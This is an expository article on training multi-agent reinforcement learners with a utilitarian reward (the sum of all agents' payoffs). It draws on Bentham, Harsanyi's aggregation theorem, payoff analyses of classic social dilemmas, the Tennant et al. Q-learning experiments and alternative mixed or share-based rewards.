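# Utilitarian reward design for artificial agents: rewarding each agent with the total utility of all

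## Utilitarianism, reward and social dilemmas

Utilitarian reward design trains artificial agents by rewarding each one with the summed payoffs of everyone its actions affect, rather than with its own payoff alone, which is the more common choice. The moral idea comes from utilitarianism, a family of theories that judge an act right or wrong by the total well-being it produces. The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have tried the approach mostly in simple games where a group of self-interested agents earns less than a group that cooperates. Other designers mix an agent's own payoff with the payoffs of others or with a measure of fairness, reward an agent for following a rule, or leave it self-interested and change the incentives it faces.

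### Bentham's principle and the modern formula

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the first systematic account of utilitarianism in 1789. In its opening chapter, *The Principle of Utility*, he describes a principle that "approves or disapproves of every action whatsoever" by its apparent tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of the person or community whose interest is in question. He considers a community a fictitious body whose interest is the sum of its members' interests.

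To do the sum, he starts with one person whom the act affects and values each pleasure and pain it produces by its intensity, duration, certainty and how soon it comes. He adds the further pleasures and pains that follow from the first ones, then subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure to get that person's balance. He repeats this for everyone else affected and sets the good balances against the bad.

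An act can satisfy this procedure without being the best one available. In Bentham's wording, an action conforms to the principle when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than it tends to diminish it. Suppose a town can build one of two drains, and the first would add a net 5 units of happiness and the second a net 8. Building either one conforms to the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines act consequentialism more strictly: an act is right if and only if its net good is greater than that of any other act open to the agent at the time, so building the first drain would be wrong.

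Machine learning researchers tend to work with the strict version. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained agents on rewards modelled on several moral theories. They describe utilitarianism as the view that actions are moral if they maximise total utility for all agents in a society, and they cite Bentham for it. There is some justification for this. In a note to the 1823 edition of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham names the greatest happiness of all those concerned as the only right and proper end of human action, which is much closer to maximising than his main text. He also introduced the word "maximising" into English, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*.

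The better-known slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", is a poor guide to either version, and Bentham later distanced himself from it. Read literally, it could favour enslaving 1% of a population to benefit the other 99%, however miserable the 1% become, whereas a sum of utilities counts their misery in full.

Rewarding each agent with the total utility of all agents keeps only part of classical utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the classical theory into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a theorist can accept some and drop others. The reward keeps the claims about maximising, adding up and giving everyone equal weight, but drops the claim that pleasure is the only good. The classical theory also covers all people or all sentient beings, whereas "all agents in a society" may mean two programs playing a game.

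### What "utility" refers to

For the classical utilitarians, utility was pleasure and the absence of pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this "experienced utility" and separate it from "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a decision. The two can differ in one person because people make systematic errors when they look back on an episode, and these errors can lead them to prefer an option that is plainly worse.

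Preference utilitarians instead count the satisfaction of desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how this differs from counting pleasure. The machine gives a person blissful but false experiences of friendship and success. Plugging in is a gain if pleasure is what counts, but if the person wants real friends, that preference remains unsatisfied however pleasant the illusion.

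"Utility" has a third use in game theory. *Lessons from economics*, an essay on what ethics can take from that discipline, explains that the word is a technical term there for a representation of preferences and need not refer to a person's good. Economists encourage confusion by using the same word for both. The connection with anyone's good is even weaker in a learning experiment. A program that gets 4 points for an action, because the experimenter wrote a 4 in a table, has felt nothing and had no preferences before training.

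"Payoff" is the safer word for such a number, and "total" is the safer word for the unweighted sum of all the agents' payoffs. Adding payoffs together assumes that a point for one agent is worth the same as a point for another.

### Three games and two reasons to defect

A social dilemma is a situation in which choices that are rational for each individual give everyone less than cooperation would. In the simplest models, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without communicating. Game theorists label a player's payoffs R for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection. The numbers below come from Tennant and colleagues. In each cell, the first payoff goes to the row player and the second to the column player.

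The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after two suspects who are questioned separately. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect). The payoffs here are R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player has two motives to defect. The first is greed, since defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3 (T > R), and the second is fear, since defecting against a defector earns 2 instead of 1 (P > S). Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 2 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each.

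In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, somebody has to make a sacrifice or everyone suffers. The name Chicken comes from a game in which two drivers head straight at each other, and cooperating means swerving. The payoffs are R = 4, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 1.

| Volunteer's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Greed is still a reason to defect, because a player who expects the other to volunteer gets 5 by defecting and 4 by volunteering. But fear no longer is, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 2 by volunteering and only 1 by defecting. Both players could still defect out of greed and get 1 each, the worst outcome in the table.

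The Stag Hunt has the reverse pattern. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs are R = 5, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2.

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner hunts the stag does better by hunting it too, since a share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare is worth 4. The only reason to defect is fear that the partner will defect first.

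These games differ in their equilibria, the combinations of choices from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own choice. If the agents are selfish, so that each one's reward is its own payoff, and they play once without randomising, the Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The Volunteer's Dilemma has two, and in each of them one player cooperates while the other defects. The Stag Hunt also has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

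Only the Prisoner's Dilemma strictly fits the definition of a social dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a lone defector is better off than under mutual cooperation, and in the Stag Hunt, selfish agents can settle on the best outcome if they trust each other enough. In all three tables, though, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, at 6, 8 and 10 points respectively.

Many dilemmas involve more than two parties, and the standard model for those is the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. If four people have 10 coins each and the organiser doubles the pot, each coin contributed returns half a coin to every member, so the giver loses half a coin and the group as a whole gains one. If all four contribute everything,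 each ends with 20. If one holds back, that person ends with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 10.

Unlike the two-player games, the public goods game allows partial contributions, which can affect how cooperative an agent looks. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), agents built on large language models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, with every model tested. One possible explanation is that partial contributions earn partial credit, so the researchers also scored the games counting only full contributions as moral.

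### Standard, procedure and reward

A designer who wants agents to reach the cells with high total payoffs in these tables could program them to add up everyone's payoffs before every move. Utilitarians have rarely asked people to do this. Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out his calculation before every moral judgement, though he thought people should keep it in mind. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, explicitly distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the utilitarian standard to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers do not calculate the forces before they swing. The standard can even count against calculating utilities to make decisions, because people who try often miscalculate and do harm.

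A training reward differs from both a moral standard and a decision procedure. It is a number that the learner receives after acting and that changes how it acts in future. A designer may choose the reward with a moral standard in mind, but the decision procedure that training produces is not guaranteed to meet that standard. Tennant and colleagues rewarded one agent for equal payoffs, but it achieved less equality than agents with other moral rewards because it had not finished learning on some runs.

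For the same reason, the phrase "utilitarian agent" describes only how the agent was trained. It doesn't imply that the agent believes in utilitarianism or can reason about anyone's welfare.

### Learning from a reward

Write u_i for the payoff of agent i and r_i for the reward on which it learns. For a selfish agent, r_i = u_i. The utilitarian reward for an agent in a group of n is

r_i = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n

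The right-hand side is the same for every i, so all the utilitarian agents in a group receive the same reward. The payoffs stay the same, and only the learning signal changes. Researchers call this signal an intrinsic reward because the designer defines it, whereas the payoffs come from the environment.

A reinforcement learning agent learns its behaviour from such a signal. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In the experiments of Tennant and colleagues, two agents play one of the three games for 10,000 rounds. Each agent has two possible actions, and the state is the pair of actions from the previous round, so there are four possible states.

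Their agents use Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each of the eight combinations of state and action. A Q-value is a running estimate of the reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and chooses the actions with the highest Q-values from then on. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.90 per round, so a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point ten rounds away about 0.35.

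After every round the agent corrects one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor, and "max" is the higher of the two Q-values in s′. The term in square brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one. The learning rate α, 0.01 in these experiments, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

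Suppose all Q-values in a Prisoner's Dilemma are 0 and both players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent now defects and its opponent cooperates, the agent's payoff is 4 and the opponent's is 1. A selfish agent's reward is 4, so its new Q-value for defecting after mutual cooperation is 0 + 0.01 × (4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.04. A utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, 5, so its new Q-value is 0.05.

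If the agent had cooperated instead, the payoffs would have been 3 and 3, and the same calculation would give the selfish agent 0.03 for cooperating and the utilitarian agent 0.06. So once each agent has tried both actions against a cooperator, the selfish agent values defecting more and the utilitarian agent values cooperating more.

At first the agents ignore these values and choose entirely at random, which lets them try everything. The share of random moves then falls steadily to zero over the run. The learning rate is small, so no single lucky or unlucky round changes a Q-value much. After many rounds, a Q-value therefore resembles Bentham's "tendency" of an act more than an assessment of the act on any one occasion, although it covers only the consequences that the reward reflects.

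At a discount factor of γ = 0.90, a selfish agent does better to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. Cooperating forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points, while defecting earns 4 points now and 2 in each later round, for a discounted total of 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. Whether the agent learns this depends on what its opponent does during training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Tennant and colleagues, selfish agents learned to defect against everyone.

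Each agent in these experiments is an independent learner, meaning that it learns from its own experience and treats the other agent as part of its environment. Because the other agent is also learning and updating its own table, an estimate that was accurate early in the run may be wrong a few thousand rounds later. This instability and the chance to punish or influence an opponent in later rounds make the equilibria of repeated games hard to calculate, so researchers often have to run the agents and see what they do.

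## The case for rewarding every agent with the total

Anyone who rewards an agent with the total assumes that payoffs should be combined by adding them. The classical utilitarians said little to defend this assumption. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham tells readers to sum the effects on each person but never argues for summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem is about how to rank outcomes, so it supports using the total as a training reward only when combined with some game theory.

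### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns choices under risk. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as an even chance of getting wet or staying dry. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to rank prospects, gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by their average utility, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. A ranking fits the theory if it meets four conditions:

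- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both A and B does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

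Harsanyi assumes that these conditions hold for each person's ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person, and for the overall ranking of prospects by how good they are all things considered. His third premise, the Pareto principle, connects the personal rankings to the overall one. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

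The conclusion is that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this with little more than the rules of probability, and a small example is enough to follow the proof. Suppose Maya and Leo can each get no holiday, a short one or a long one. On each person's scale, no holiday has utility 0 and a long one has utility 1. If a short holiday is exactly as good for Maya as a 60% chance of a long one, its utility for her is 0.6. Suppose its utility for Leo is 0.3. Let W(x, y) be the overall value of Maya getting x and Leo getting y, and set W(none, none) to 0.

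Now compare two coin tosses. The first decides whether both of them get a short holiday or neither does. The second decides which one of them gets a short holiday while the other gets none. Maya has an even chance of a short holiday in both cases, and so does Leo. The two prospects are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall:

½ W(short, short) + ½ W(none, none) = ½ W(short, none) + ½ W(none, short)

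Since W(none, none) is 0, W(short, short) must equal W(short, none) + W(none, short), which means the value of two holidays is the sum of their separate values.

Those separate values also follow each person's own scale. If Leo gets nothing either way, a short holiday for Maya is as good overall as a 60% chance of a long one, so W(short, none) = 0.6 × W(long, none). Call W(long, none) Maya's weight, w_M, and define Leo's weight, w_L, in the same way. The overall value of two short holidays is then 0.6 w_M + 0.3 w_L. For n people with utilities U_1 to U_n, the general result is

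W = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + … + w_n U_n

The Pareto principle makes every weight positive, because it counts any change that benefits one person and harms nobody else as an improvement overall. Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, which allows a weight to be zero or negative.

Maya and Leo always end up equal after the first coin toss and never after the second. A critic who thinks equality matters in itself could prefer the first toss even though each person's chances are the same in both, and would then have to reject the Pareto principle for prospects. This seems to me the most serious objection to the premises, and it is why some designers add a fairness term to the reward.

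*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly stays close to a weighted sum. Disagreement about probabilities is a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes that everyone uses the same ones. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to combining several objectives into one reward, notes that it fails if people rely on their own subjective probabilities. The paper also finds that when the objectives discount the future differently, the combined reward has to depend on past events as well as on the current state and action. Agents that all discount at 0.90 per round, like those of Tennant and colleagues, avoid this second problem.

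The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have about 3.2. Summing utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no single precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi could not have confused utility with some independent quantity.

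The objection matters less for a program playing a game. A selfish Q-learner estimates average reward, so it treats a 50% chance of 4 points, and otherwise nothing, the same as a certain 2 points. Its payoffs therefore already behave like utilities in Harsanyi's sense. But if the points stand for people's income or health, the designer still has to show that the points measure income or health on a suitable scale.

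### The weights the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises don't determine how Maya's weight compares with Leo's, so if there is only one short holiday to give away, the theorem is consistent with giving it to either of them. If the weights are equal, it should go to Maya, since 0.6 is more than 0.3. If Leo's weight is three times Maya's, it should go to Leo, since 0.9 is more than 0.6.

Rescaling people's utilities can always turn a weighted sum into an unweighted one. If Leo's scale runs from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, his short holiday has utility 0.9, and a plain sum of the two utilities ranks the options as the weighted sum did. An unweighted sum therefore doesn't by itself give people equal weight. To do that in a meaningful sense, a theorist has to say when a unit of one person's utility is as large as a unit of another's.

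Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality to Harsanyi's premises, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together, the principle and the premises yield an unweighted sum on one common scale, but the principle makes sense only if well-being is comparable between people. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis (2024)* likewise concludes that Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of a utility unit is meaningful. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation (2026)* derives equal weights by adding other conditions to Harsanyi's. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on the meaning of well-being, accepts that his theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

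The utilitarian reward gives every agent's utility a weight of 1, and changing the weights can change what agents learn. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. With equal weights, mutual cooperation is the best outcome, at 6 points. If the row player's points count three times as much as the column player's, mutual cooperation is worth 3 × 3 + 3 = 12, but the outcome in which only the row player defects is worth 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The weighted reward would therefore train the column player to cooperate while the row player defects. Mutual cooperation is the single best outcome only if each player's points count less than twice as much as the other's.

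### Why the best outcome is an equilibrium

Harsanyi's theorem ranks outcomes but does not cover how to bring them about, so a designer could accept equal weights and still not train agents on the total. The game-theoretic argument for the utilitarian reward is that it removes conflict between the agents. Selfish agents may each have a reason to abandon an outcome even though they would all be worse off if they all did. When every agent's reward is the total, no agent can gain by abandoning the outcome with the highest total.

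Let G(a) be the total utility when the agents choose the combination of actions a, and let a* be a combination with the highest total. If, starting from a*, one agent changes its action and the others do not, its reward becomes the total of the new combination, which cannot be higher than G(a*). So no agent can gain by changing its action alone.

The proof works for any number of agents and any payoffs, as long as a highest total exists. It also extends to repeated games in which all agents discount the future at the same rate, where a* is the combination of strategies with the highest discounted total. The agents need no threats to sustain this equilibrium, whereas selfish agents can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only if defection now leads to lower payoffs later.

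Rewarding every agent with the total also ensures that agents eventually settle on their choices if they switch one at a time, and only when switching raises their own reward. Each switch then raises the total, so the agents can never return to a combination of choices they have left. If the game has finitely many combinations, they must eventually reach an equilibrium, where no agent can raise its reward by switching alone. This equilibrium may not be the best one, and the argument does not cover agents that all learn at once, because they do not take turns.

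Selfish agents have no such guarantee. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever has just lost would do better by turning over their coin, so the switching never ends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish switching ends at mutual defection, which has the lowest total. Starting from mutual cooperation, one agent defects and the total falls from 6 to 5, then the other defects and it falls to 4. Utilitarian agents starting from mutual defection would switch to cooperation one at a time, raising the total from 4 to 5 and then to 6.

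### When a utilitarian agent cooperates

In a symmetric two-player game, a utilitarian agent needs to compare only three totals. Mutual cooperation gives 2R, mutual defection gives 2P, and if exactly one player cooperates the total is S + T, whichever player it is.

If the other player cooperates, the utilitarian agent's reward is 2R for cooperating and S + T for defecting, so it should cooperate when 2R > S + T. If the other player defects, the agent's reward is S + T for cooperating and 2P for defecting, so it should cooperate when S + T > 2P. When both inequalities hold, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

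All three games from Tennant and colleagues satisfy both inequalities:

| Game | Both cooperate (2R) | One cooperates (S + T) | Both defect (2P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Cooperation was therefore a utilitarian agent's best reply in every round of every game. Payoffs that violate one of the inequalities are easy to construct, and they can leave utilitarian agents with a coordination problem.

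In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. Switching therefore lowers a selfish agent's reward by 1 point but raises a utilitarian agent's reward by 1 point, because the utilitarian agent's reward includes both players' payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, switching to cooperation against a defector changes the payoffs by the same amounts, so a utilitarian agent has no reason to wait until it trusts its partner. Rewarding the total removes both greed and fear, because both are concerns about the agent's own payoff.

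The public goods game works the same way. When four players equally share a doubled pot, a selfish player keeps each coin because they would lose half a coin by contributing it, while a utilitarian player contributes it because the group gains one. In general, utilitarian players contribute whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, while selfish players in a single round contribute only if it is larger than the number of players.

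### The 2023 experiment

Tennant and colleagues tested whether learning agents behave as this arithmetic implies. They compared six types of agent, which differed only in the reward on which they learned. Besides selfish and utilitarian agents, there were four others:

- The deontological agent, named after theories of moral duty, incurred a penalty for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round.
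- The kindness agent earned a reward whenever it cooperated.
- The equality agent earned more the closer the two payoffs were to each other.
- The mixed agent's reward gave equal weight to equality and kindness.

The researchers paired each type with itself and every other type, making 21 pairings, and ran all of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Both agents in a pair used tabular Q-learning for 10,000 rounds, starting with entirely random moves. The researchers repeated every pairing 100 times with new random seeds and starting states.

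They recorded what the agents did in the final round and computed three measures over the whole run. The first, collective return, is the sum of both agents' payoffs. The second adds up an equality score for each round, which is 1 when the payoffs are equal and 0.4 when they are 4 and 1. The third measures how the worse-off agent did by adding up the lower payoff in each round.

Two utilitarian agents cooperated at the end of every run in all three games. Selfish agents did much worse with each other, and they often took advantage of utilitarian partners:

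| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two utilitarian agents | Both cooperated in 100% of runs | Both cooperated in 100% | Both cooperated in 100% |
| Two selfish agents | Both defected in 100% | Both cooperated in 21% | Both defected in 36% |
| Utilitarian and selfish | Selfish agent exploited the other in 100% | Exploitation in 56–57%, mutual cooperation in over 40% | Mutual cooperation in over 55%, exploitation in at most 43% |

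In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian agent facing a selfish one ended each run with a payoff of 1, while its opponent got 4. Cooperating was still the choice the utilitarian agent's reward favoured, because the total was 5 and would have been 4 if both had defected.

The utilitarian reward raised collective return more than the selfish or equality rewards did. The deontological, kindness and mixed rewards did just as well, and agents with any of these four rewards always cooperated with one another. The mixed agent was almost indistinguishable from the kindness agent. Two equality agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma ended in mutual defection in half the runs because they learned slowly. When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent learned to cooperate in every run.

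The researchers also trained each type of agent against opponents with fixed strategies. One opponent always defected, which isolates the second inequality, S + T > 2P. The utilitarian agent kept cooperating with it in all three games. Against an opponent that moved at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian agent also cooperated every time and was exploited in about half the rounds.

### What the payoffs predicted and what the experiment added

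Much of this was predictable from the payoff tables. Cooperation was always the better reply for a utilitarian agent, so two of them would cooperate as long as they learned the values of their actions correctly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent earns more by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, so exploitation was also predictable.

The tie between the utilitarian reward and its rivals also follows from the payoff tables. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total in all three games, so any reward that makes both agents cooperate will reach it. Mutual cooperation also gives equal payoffs and the highest minimum payoff, so the other two outcome measures could not show whether maximising the total can reduce equality or leave the worse-off agent with less. The study is good evidence that the utilitarian reward does better than a selfish one in these games, but it gives no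 reason to prefer the utilitarian reward to a simple reward for cooperating.

One argument for the utilitarian reward is that it needs only the payoffs, whereas the kindness reward works only if the designer already knows which action counts as cooperating. In a more complicated environment, nobody may have labelled the actions. The designer also doesn't have to choose how large to make the utilitarian reward. Tennant and colleagues had to make that choice for the kindness reward and the deontological penalty, and settled on 5 points to match the largest payoffs in the games.

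In the experiment, two independent learners found the best outcome while each was adapting to a partner that kept changing. An equilibrium argument can't establish this, because it shows only that agents have no reason to leave the best outcome once they reach it.

The early random phase probably helped. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, a utilitarian agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma averages 5.5 points for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting. In each of the other two games, the averages are 7.5 and 4.5. Cooperation therefore earns more on average even before the partner has learned anything.

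Success depended on that random phase. In a further test, Tennant and colleagues had agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma make random moves only 5% of the time throughout. Two utilitarian agents then settled into each of the four possible combinations of actions in about a quarter of the runs, so mutual defection was about as common as mutual cooperation. The researchers found that early experience largely determined the result. All Q-values start at 0 and every total in the game is positive, so the first action an agent tries in a state immediately has a higher value than the untried one. An agent that rarely experiments can stay with that action for the rest of the run.

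Deontological and kindness agents learned to cooperate with their own kind under both settings, which counts in favour of rewards for following rules. A kindness agent earns its reward by cooperating, whatever its partner does, while a utilitarian agent has to learn from totals that also depend on its partner's moves.

The results for selfish agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt were harder to predict. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent should defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma and cooperate in the Stag Hunt. Selfish agents did this when the researchers gave them a partner that cooperated from the first round. But a utilitarian partner moves at random early on, and against random moves a selfish agent averages 3 points from either action in both games. The agent may then come to favour whichever action happens to score better at first, which would explain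 why selfish agents sometimes cooperated in the Volunteer's Dilemma and sometimes exploited their partners in the Stag Hunt.

### A single owner of all the agents

The case for the utilitarian reward is strongest when one party owns all the agents and wants the highest total. For example, suppose two of a company's warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle. If the first robot reverses, it loses 5 seconds and saves the second robot 20. A robot trained only on its own delivery time has no reason to reverse, but one trained on the fleet's total does, because reversing saves the fleet 15 seconds. The company benefits from that saving regardless of which robot's deliveries get faster.

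The company that owns the robots can also choose how to weight their utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. A second of delay costs the company the same for any robot, so equal weights are appropriate, but if one robot is carrying urgent medicine, the company can give its delays a larger weight. The company sets every robot's reward, so the fleet will contain selfish agents only if the company includes them. It can also train the robots in simulation, where thousands of random moves do little harm.

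If one company owns all the robots, it makes no difference to the company if the same robot does most of the reversing. But if two firms own the robots, the firm whose robot keeps giving way has good reason to retrain it on its own delivery times, because that firm bears the delays while its competitor benefits.

A single owner may still leave people out of the total. When warehouse staff have to wait for robots to pass, their lost time lowers the total only if the company counts it.

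## The case for weighing own payoff, others' payoffs and fairness

The utilitarian reward gives every other agent's payoff the same weight as the agent's own. In many social dilemmas, a smaller weight on others' payoffs is enough to make cooperation the better choice, so some designers weight each agent's own payoff more heavily. Others also reward an even distribution of payoffs. In some experiments, agents trained on such mixed rewards have reached a higher total payoff than agents trained on the total itself.

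### How much weight cooperation needs

The simplest mixed reward for agent i, playing with agent j, is

r_i = u_i + w u_j

where w is the weight on the other agent's payoff. A selfish agent has w = 0 and a utilitarian agent has w = 1.

Suppose the other player cooperates. If the agent cooperates too, its reward is R + wR, and if it defects, its reward is T + wS. Cooperating is at least as good when

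w ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting, and the denominator is what its defection costs the other player. Now suppose the other player defects. Cooperating earns S + wT and defecting earns P + wP, so the agent needs

w ≥ (P − S) / (T − P)

In both cases, the smallest sufficient weight is what the agent loses by cooperating divided by what the other player gains. At exactly that weight, the agent is indifferent between cooperating and not, so a designer would choose a slightly larger one.

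Both fractions equal 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, and 1/3 in another common version with the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1.

| Game (R, S, T, P) | Least w against a cooperator | Least w against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 1, 4, 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 4, 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (4, 2, 5, 1) | 1/2 | below 0 |
| Stag Hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | below 0 | 1/2 |

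A value below 0 means that even a selfish agent would cooperate. Both fractions are below 1 exactly when 2R > S + T and S + T > 2P, the conditions under which a utilitarian agent always cooperates. So whenever full weight makes cooperation strictly better, some smaller weight does too.

A smaller weight can also make an agent distinguish between cooperators and defectors. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2, the fractions are 1/4 and 2/3. An agent with w = 1/2 cooperates with a cooperator, for a reward of 6 instead of 5, but defects against a defector, for a reward of 3 instead of 2.5. A utilitarian agent cooperates with both and gets a payoff of 0 against the defector. However, two agents with w = 1/2 can get stuck in mutual defection, as in the Stag Hunt. Agents can't distinguish between cooperators and defectors this way in the first two games in the table, because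 the threshold weight is the same against both.

The main argument against a smaller weight is that the designer has to know the payoffs in advance to choose it. The warehouse robot that loses 5 seconds to save another 20 will reverse if w is at least 1/4. If reversing saves the other robot only 8 seconds, a robot with w = 1/2 stays put because half of 8 is less than 5, and the fleet misses a net saving of 3 seconds. For any weight below 1, there are sacrifices that would raise the total but that the agent will turn down, and for any weight above 1, there are sacrifices that lower the total but that the agent will make. A weight of 1 is more than most single games require, but it is the only weight that gets all of these trade-offs right.

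### The share an agent can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) approach the same problem by asking how much of its own payoff an agent can keep. Each agent retains a share s and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so its reward is

r_i = s u_i + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' payoffs)

The symmetrical self-interest level, written s*, is the largest s at which cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do. A high s* means agents need to care only a little about one another to cooperate. With two players, w = (1 − s) / s, so s* is 3/4 in the game with a threshold weight of 1/3 and 2/3 in the game with a threshold weight of 1/2.

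The level s* falls as groups grow. If n players each play the 3, 0, 4, 1 game with everyone else and average their payoffs, s* is 3 / (n + 2), which is 3/4 for two players and 1/4 for ten. It falls only because there are more players to share with, since the weight an agent puts on each other player, relative to its own, stays at 1/3. With ten players, for example, each agent keeps 1/4 of its payoff and gives 1/12 to each of the other nine. At s = 1/n all the weights are equal, and each agent's reward is the total divided by n, which ranks outcomes just as the utilitarian reward does.

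In the four-player public goods game with a doubled pot, a player who gives one coin loses half a coin on net, and each of the three others gains half a coin. The threshold weight is therefore 1/3, and s* is 1/2.

Sharing equally can make agents give away more than necessary if their choices affect only some of the others. Suppose three players form a ring, and each one can either take 1 point by defecting or give 3 points to the next player by cooperating. With equal sharing, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its payoff before defecting earns it more than cooperating. If each player shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep up to 3/4. At that limit, defecting earns 3/4 of a point, and cooperating earns the same amount, a quarter of the neighbour's 3 points.

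To find the smallest transfers for any such game, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares t_ij of player i's payoff that go to player j, including the share t_ii that player i keeps. The program makes the smallest of the kept shares as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

- Each share lies between 0 and 1, and each player's shares add up to 1.
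- For every player and every combination of the other players' choices, cooperating earns at least as much after transfers as defecting.

The resulting value is the general self-interest level. In the ring, it stays at 3/4 regardless of the number of players, while the level under equal sharing keeps falling as players are added. The second condition produces n × 2^(n−1) inequalities, which makes the level impractical to compute for large groups. In one test game, the program took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17.

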